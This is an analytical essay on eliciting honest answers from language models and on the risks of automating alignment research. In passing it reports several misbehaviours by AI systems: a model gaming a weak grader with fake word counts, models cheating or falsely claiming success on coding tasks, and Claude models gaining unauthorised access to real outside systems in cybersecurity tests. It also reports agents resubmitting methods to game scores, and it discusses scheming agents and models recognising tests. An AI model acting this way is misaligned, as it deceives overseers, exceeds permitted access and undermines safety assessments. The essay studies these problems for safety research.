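The left-hand term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the other term discourages the probe from giving 50% to everything. Probabilities of 90% and 20% give a loss of 0.05, while 50% and 50% give 0.25. CCS therefore pushes the probe to be certain even on questions the model can't answer, which makes it a poor starting point for abstention.

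Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten labelled datasets of tasks that people can do, such as judging whether a film review is positive. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. When the prompt contained wrong answers, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is good evidence that a model's activity can contain better answers than its output, but it comes mainly from one model, because most of the others resisted the misleading prompts.

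CCS doesn't determine which of its two groups of answers is true. The researchers used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which again required knowing the correct answers, although they describe a way to choose without them in principle.

A more serious criticism is that properties other than truth can satisfy the same loss. If a prompt mentions that Alice thinks the answer is yes, she agrees with one version and disagrees with the other, so her opinion separates the two just as truth does. Canavan and colleagues report that Farquhar and co-workers showed in 2023 that CCS could sort statements by a character's opinion instead of by correctness. What most people believe can separate the versions in the same way, so a probe could find a human simulator's answers inside the model.

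Canavan and colleagues tried a wider range of methods and distractions. They stated that a character agreed with one of the solutions to a mathematics problem, added exclamation marks, or changed the problem's tense. When the methods were used to judge whether politicians' statements were accurate, most detected the statements' political leaning instead. No method worked reliably, even though the researchers had used correct labels to choose which layer of the model to read. Combining methods helped only partly.

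### Labels that fit together

A newer method looks for a set of labels that makes sense as a whole. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label its own training examples. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, then adds or changes labels one at a time to raise the score

*U* = α*P* − *I*.

*P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I* counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. *P* is high if the labels follow a single rule the model has learned. Calling every answer true would also make the labels easy to predict, but *I* would penalise this, since two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right.

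Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at checking school mathematics and recognising common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues also tried a task that people do badly, identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five annotators were right only 60% of the time, while the method reached 80%, the same as training on true labels. The researchers knew the answers because the bloggers had reported their own gender. This test is especially useful because a model that merely imitated the annotators would have scored much lower.

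The method fails if the model doesn't already treat the intended concept as important. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing. It could also settle on a coherent set of false beliefs. The result on common misconceptions is some evidence against this, but people have published corrections of those misconceptions, so the model may have learned both from its training text.

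### Training a model to confess

Another approach is to have the model report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, on request, follows its answer with a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer. The model can therefore keep a reward it got by cheating and earn another by admitting it.

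Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty should be the easiest way to earn this reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so it gets more reward by cheating. A false confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but the model can prove that it cheated by pointing to the trick. If the judge accepts that proof more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward than a false one.

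OpenAI tested this by asking a model for texts with an exact number of words in each sentence and having a second model, which was bad at counting, grade them. The trained model learned to write a number after a sentence to make it look the right length. In one example, it wrote "(12)" after a sentence of 11 words. As training went on, the grader became worse at noticing such failures, but the trained model's confessions, which the same weak model judged, became more accurate until it admitted nearly all its failures. The researchers could check this result because anyone can count words.

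Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That would be about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of all cases, but 44% if it did so in a tenth. The experiments were small, and Barak and colleagues found that confessions on one test appeared to get worse with training. Most of the apparent failures on that test were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

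Confession training doesn't need correct labels, which makes it attractive for tasks that are hard to supervise. But almost all the missed confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. Unintended plausible wrong answers often arise in such cases, for example when a model has learned a misconception and so can't report the error.

The argument for honesty is also weaker when the judge can't understand the flaw. Suppose the judge would accept "I found no problems" 98% of the time but recognise a true explanation of a subtle error only 90% of the time. The model then gets more reward on average by not mentioning the error. Confessions are therefore most trustworthy when a failure is hard to find but easy to confirm once pointed out, as with many bugs in code. They help less with fuzzy judgements that people still dispute after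 seeing the evidence.

### When the experimenters know the answers

Measuring success in most of these experiments required correct labels, or at least a stronger judge, so the tests cover only questions that someone or something could check. If a model makes no errors on 1,000 randomly chosen questions that people can check, its error rate on questions from the same source is probably below 0.3%. The result gives no such limit for questions people can't check, because these don't come from the same source.

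More checkable questions wouldn't solve the problem. Where experts know the answer, a model that reports the truth and one that reports what experts believe give the same answers with similar confidence. Sandwiching, which tests non-experts against experts, can reveal that a model imitates the non-experts, but not that it imitates the experts. The two kinds of model give different answers only where the experts are wrong, and there the experts would mark the truthful model's answers as incorrect.

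Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well a model generalises to a task without being able to evaluate its performance on that task. In their view, researchers could either learn enough about how models generalise to predict it, or improve oversight enough to judge the hard task, for example through debate.

Research completed after a model's training data ends offers a partial test of its stated confidence. Suppose the model states 90% confidence in its answers to 200 questions that were open when its training data ended, and later work confirms 180 of those answers. If experts at the time would have got only 120 right, the model can't simply have been repeating what they believed. This is stronger evidence than a high score on an ordinary benchmark, provided the answers were not already in the training data. But it covers only questions that researchers settled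 within a few years, and these are probably easier to check than the ones that stay open.

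## What happens when the work to be checked is alignment research?

AI companies hope that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, will do much of the research needed to align more capable systems. Plausible wrong answers in that research could lead people to approve a dangerous system. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this could happen even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work.

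### Each agent helps assess the next

The plan they examine starts with Agent 0, an agent that can do alignment experiments. Its developers first confirm that it isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers to align Agent 1 and gather evidence about whether it is scheming. If the evidence is good enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which helps to align and assess Agent 2, and so on, with agents taking over more of the research at each step. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so that aligning it stays within its predecessor's abilities.

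Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. The assessment could be a formal argument, a risk report or one person's judgement. The plan requires the estimate to be both reassuring and well calibrated. If Agent 1 will help assess Agent 2, the assessment also has to cover whether anyone will be able to judge Agent 1's research well enough.

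The plan could fail because a scheming agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, the developers at least know they have failed and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and consider developers with a convincing but wrong assessment. After a single wrong assessment, developers could put a misaligned agent to work assessing its successors. If each of ten assessments independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 40%.

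### Where judgement enters

Researchers can check whether an agent writes working code by running the code, but they can't safely check whether it would misuse an opportunity to do serious harm by giving it one. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, probes of the agent's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what these results imply about the new agent, and that task is fuzzy and hard to supervise.

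In the early stages, people would make most of these judgements, but even routine work by agents involves some. Suppose an agent runs 500 honesty tests and gets 20 replies that could be lies or misunderstandings. It labels them all misunderstandings and reports that it found no lies. That conclusion depends on 20 judgements that a reviewer may never see.

Later, agents would also invent the measures that other agents try to improve. A hidden flaw in one measure would then affect all the research that relies on it.

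### Why the errors may be harder to spot

Alignment research done by humans contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect people to miss more of the errors in research done by AI. One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Human researchers also want to impress reviewers, but they are less heavily optimised for approval. The experiments by Wen and colleagues give this argument some support, although the reading task had serious faults.

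Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer might notice the file name, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues. A scenario written by an AI system could therefore be recognisable as a test from clues that people can't see.

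Agents' mistakes are also likely to be more alike than people's, because copies of an agent share the same training and parameters. A hundred copies of one agent could all accept a questionable assumption that human researchers might disagree about. Goel and colleagues found similar mistakes in different developers' models, which suggests that using several models would only partly solve this problem.

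The volume of AI research adds to the problem, since reviewers have less time for each result and more results that might depend on each other. Companies already leave most monitoring of their internal agents to other AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, estimates that people at Anthropic read about 50 records of agents' work per week, out of roughly 100,000 that AI monitors flag as potentially harmful. These figures describe monitoring for harmful behaviour, not checking whether research is correct. A good filter could pick out the 50 most important records, but people would then depend on the filter.

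Finally, a solution for aligning a very capable system might depend on arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns learned from enormous amounts of data. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, since people can still understand most of what current models produce.

These effects may not make AI errors harder to catch overall. An unfamiliar mistake can be easier to notice than one the reviewer would also have made. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. These results show that models behave badly on some very hard tasks, but they don't show that reviewers miss this behavior. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

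### Five tests that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every piece of evidence in it is sound. Suppose developers run five tests for a dangerous flaw, and each misses it 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it in one of every 100,000 cases (0.1⁵).

Now suppose all five tests assume that the agent can't tell a test from real use. In 5% of cases this assumption fails, the agent behaves well throughout, and all five tests miss the flaw. In the other 95%, each test independently misses it about 5.3% of the time. Each test's overall miss rate is still

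0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 10%,

but the chance that all five miss the flaw is now about 5%, which is 5,000 times higher than before.

| Number of tests | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss the flaw, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

Suppose the developers initially think there is a 20% chance that the agent has the flaw, and the tests never raise false alarms. If the agent passes all five tests and the developers treat the tests as independent, they will put the chance of the flaw at about 1 in 400,000. Accounting for the shared assumption raises that chance to about 1 in 81.

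The 10% figure is correct for each test, so checking the tests one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. The developers could instead run all five on 1,000 models with known flaws and count the flaws that all five miss. They should find about 50. But if all these models are too weak to recognise a test, the assumption never fails and the developers find almost none. Each test would also appear to miss only 5.3% of flaws, so the evidence would look even stronger than before.

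Comparing the tests in pairs isn't always enough either. Suppose tests A and B each miss half of all flaws, independently, and test C misses a flaw whenever A and B give the same result. Any two of the tests both miss a quarter of the flaws, as independent tests would. But all three also miss a quarter of the flaws, while three independent tests would all miss only an eighth.

In the example with five tests, adding a sixth that relies on the same assumption would barely lower the joint miss rate of 5%. A sixth test that doesn't rely on it would lower the rate to about 0.5%, even if it also missed 10% of flaws. Developers therefore gain more from different kinds of evidence than from more of the same kind, but they may not know which assumptions their tests share. How much the tests depend on each other can also change suddenly, since one new ability in an agent could invalidate many earlier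 results at once.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, such as Bayesian belief networks, which show how uncertain claims depend on one another. But a network can include only the connections that someone has thought of. Developers could also base the assessment on a few key experiments, but if an agent chooses them, people have to trust its choice.

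Debate doesn't fully solve this problem. The opponent has no false figure to attack, because all five reported miss rates are true. It could object that the tests share an assumption, but the judge would then have to decide how likely that assumption is to fail.

### Can trial and error correct the mistakes?

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can rely on trial and error as other sciences do, because a mistake may surface only after deployment. By contrast, developers working to make AI more capable can usually try a change, measure the result and try again. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, makes a similar argument about tasks that are "unsafe to verify".

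Recent experience suggests that trial and error still works to some extent. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems because a faulty setup had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic says its audits before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. After the incidents, it added tests for the behaviour and revised its explanation. It first thought the models acted this way because they believed they were in a simulation, but later concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

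The incidents led to better tests, but only after the existing tests had failed and the models had affected real systems. The follow-up tests are also hard to interpret. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. But when Anthropic recreated that incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so it is unclear how they would behave if the danger were real.

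One of Anthropic's new monitors would also have missed the most serious incident, because it accepted the model's argument that nothing real was at stake. Shared mistakes like this can make several layers of checking fail together.

The claim that alignment can't rely on trial and error is therefore too strong for current systems, which can fail in ways that developers survive and learn from. It is more convincing for an agent that could do irreversible damage the first time it fails. How useful today's lessons are for such an agent depends on whether its failures would resemble the earlier, smaller ones.

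### Alignment problems with a measurable target

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues for automating alignment research. He points out that researchers can already measure progress on many alignment problems, for example by using the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments or automated audits of finished models. He also argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves, but only to build an automated researcher that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They could check its work because it would be in their own field.

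Leike accepts that research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, may be hard to automate. But he says these judgments take up very little of his colleagues' time, so automating the engineering would still help enormously. Agents could also make up for poor taste by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

However, the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance, since choosing the wrong thing to measure can take five minutes and invalidate months of work. Repeating an experiment reduces chance errors but doesn't correct an assumption that every run shares. If the developers ran each of the five tests ten times, they would still miss the flaw in about 5% of cases. A reader commenting on the essay adds that researchers make judgements throughout their work, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so people can't isolate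 these judgements and check them separately.

The strongest evidence for automating alignment research comes from problems with clear scores. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) then covered ten alignment problems, including sycophancy, hallucination and answering confidently instead of expressing doubt.

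For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared the results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the agents couldn't train the model to copy a stronger one.

The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

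(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Raising a score from 60% to 80%, for example, achieves half of the possible improvement. The researchers took the geometric mean of the scores across benchmarks, which is zero if any score is zero, so a method had to improve on every benchmark. They also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

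For all ten problems, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, which supports using several kinds of evidence.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results. The agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead may be luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison of human and AI researchers.

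They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 approved the agents' code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the 2.4% may leave out tricks that the model doesn't recognise.

In a smaller experiment that resembles one step of the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 5 helped to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had spent about 60 hours improving its method against that audit, so the score isn't independent evidence that the model was safe.

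Chen and colleagues, citing Bowkis and colleagues, accept that their own results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Anthropic published the study on its blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's current title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures. The study is good evidence that agents can find useful fixes once people have decided what to measure. It doesn't show that agents can recognise a failure nobody has a benchmark for, or combine many results into a trustworthy assessment.

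### Research without a score

Agents did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model receives data unlike its training data. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to run the model, and access to graphics processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

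The agents did all the engineering, including repairing their computing setup and running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dismissed promising ideas after small, poorly chosen experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget left.

In the paper on detecting unfamiliar data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". An overall safety assessment would make the same mistake if it concluded, from a few tests that found no sign of scheming, that an agent isn't scheming.

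AI reviewers identified many of the faults the human reviewers found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, rather than trying a different approach. It isn't clear how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The agents couldn't abstain from submitting a paper, which may have encouraged them to present failed attempts as a negative finding.

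This experiment is mixed evidence for the argument of Bowkis and colleagues. The agents showed poor judgement on fuzzy tasks, but the reviewers detected their errors. Those reviewers had spent months on the same questions, though, and few overseers will know the work so well. The papers were also badly written, which gave the reviewers an obvious reason to distrust them, and a later model might make the same mistakes in clearer prose.

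The sample was small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The study discloses that some of its designers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar faults, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. However, the study didn't include the strongest models available.

### Keeping the research checkable

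People still make the most important decisions about AI research. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues reported that Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, but that people at the leading companies still set the overall direction and decided whether to deploy a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to delegate some of these decisions soon, because waiting for people slows the work down. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that such a handover might seem to go well at first, which could make people complacent.

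Bowkis and colleagues propose several ways to keep human checking useful. For example, an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people have time to examine. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from these experiments alone, and more correct predictions would indicate a better summary. Reviewers would have less to read, but an accurate summary would preserve any error that the original studies shared.

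They also suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, while another team tries to find them with AI help. This would measure how many planted errors each review method misses. Because the organisers would know where the errors were, they could also check whether reviewers who missed them had become more confident in the research.
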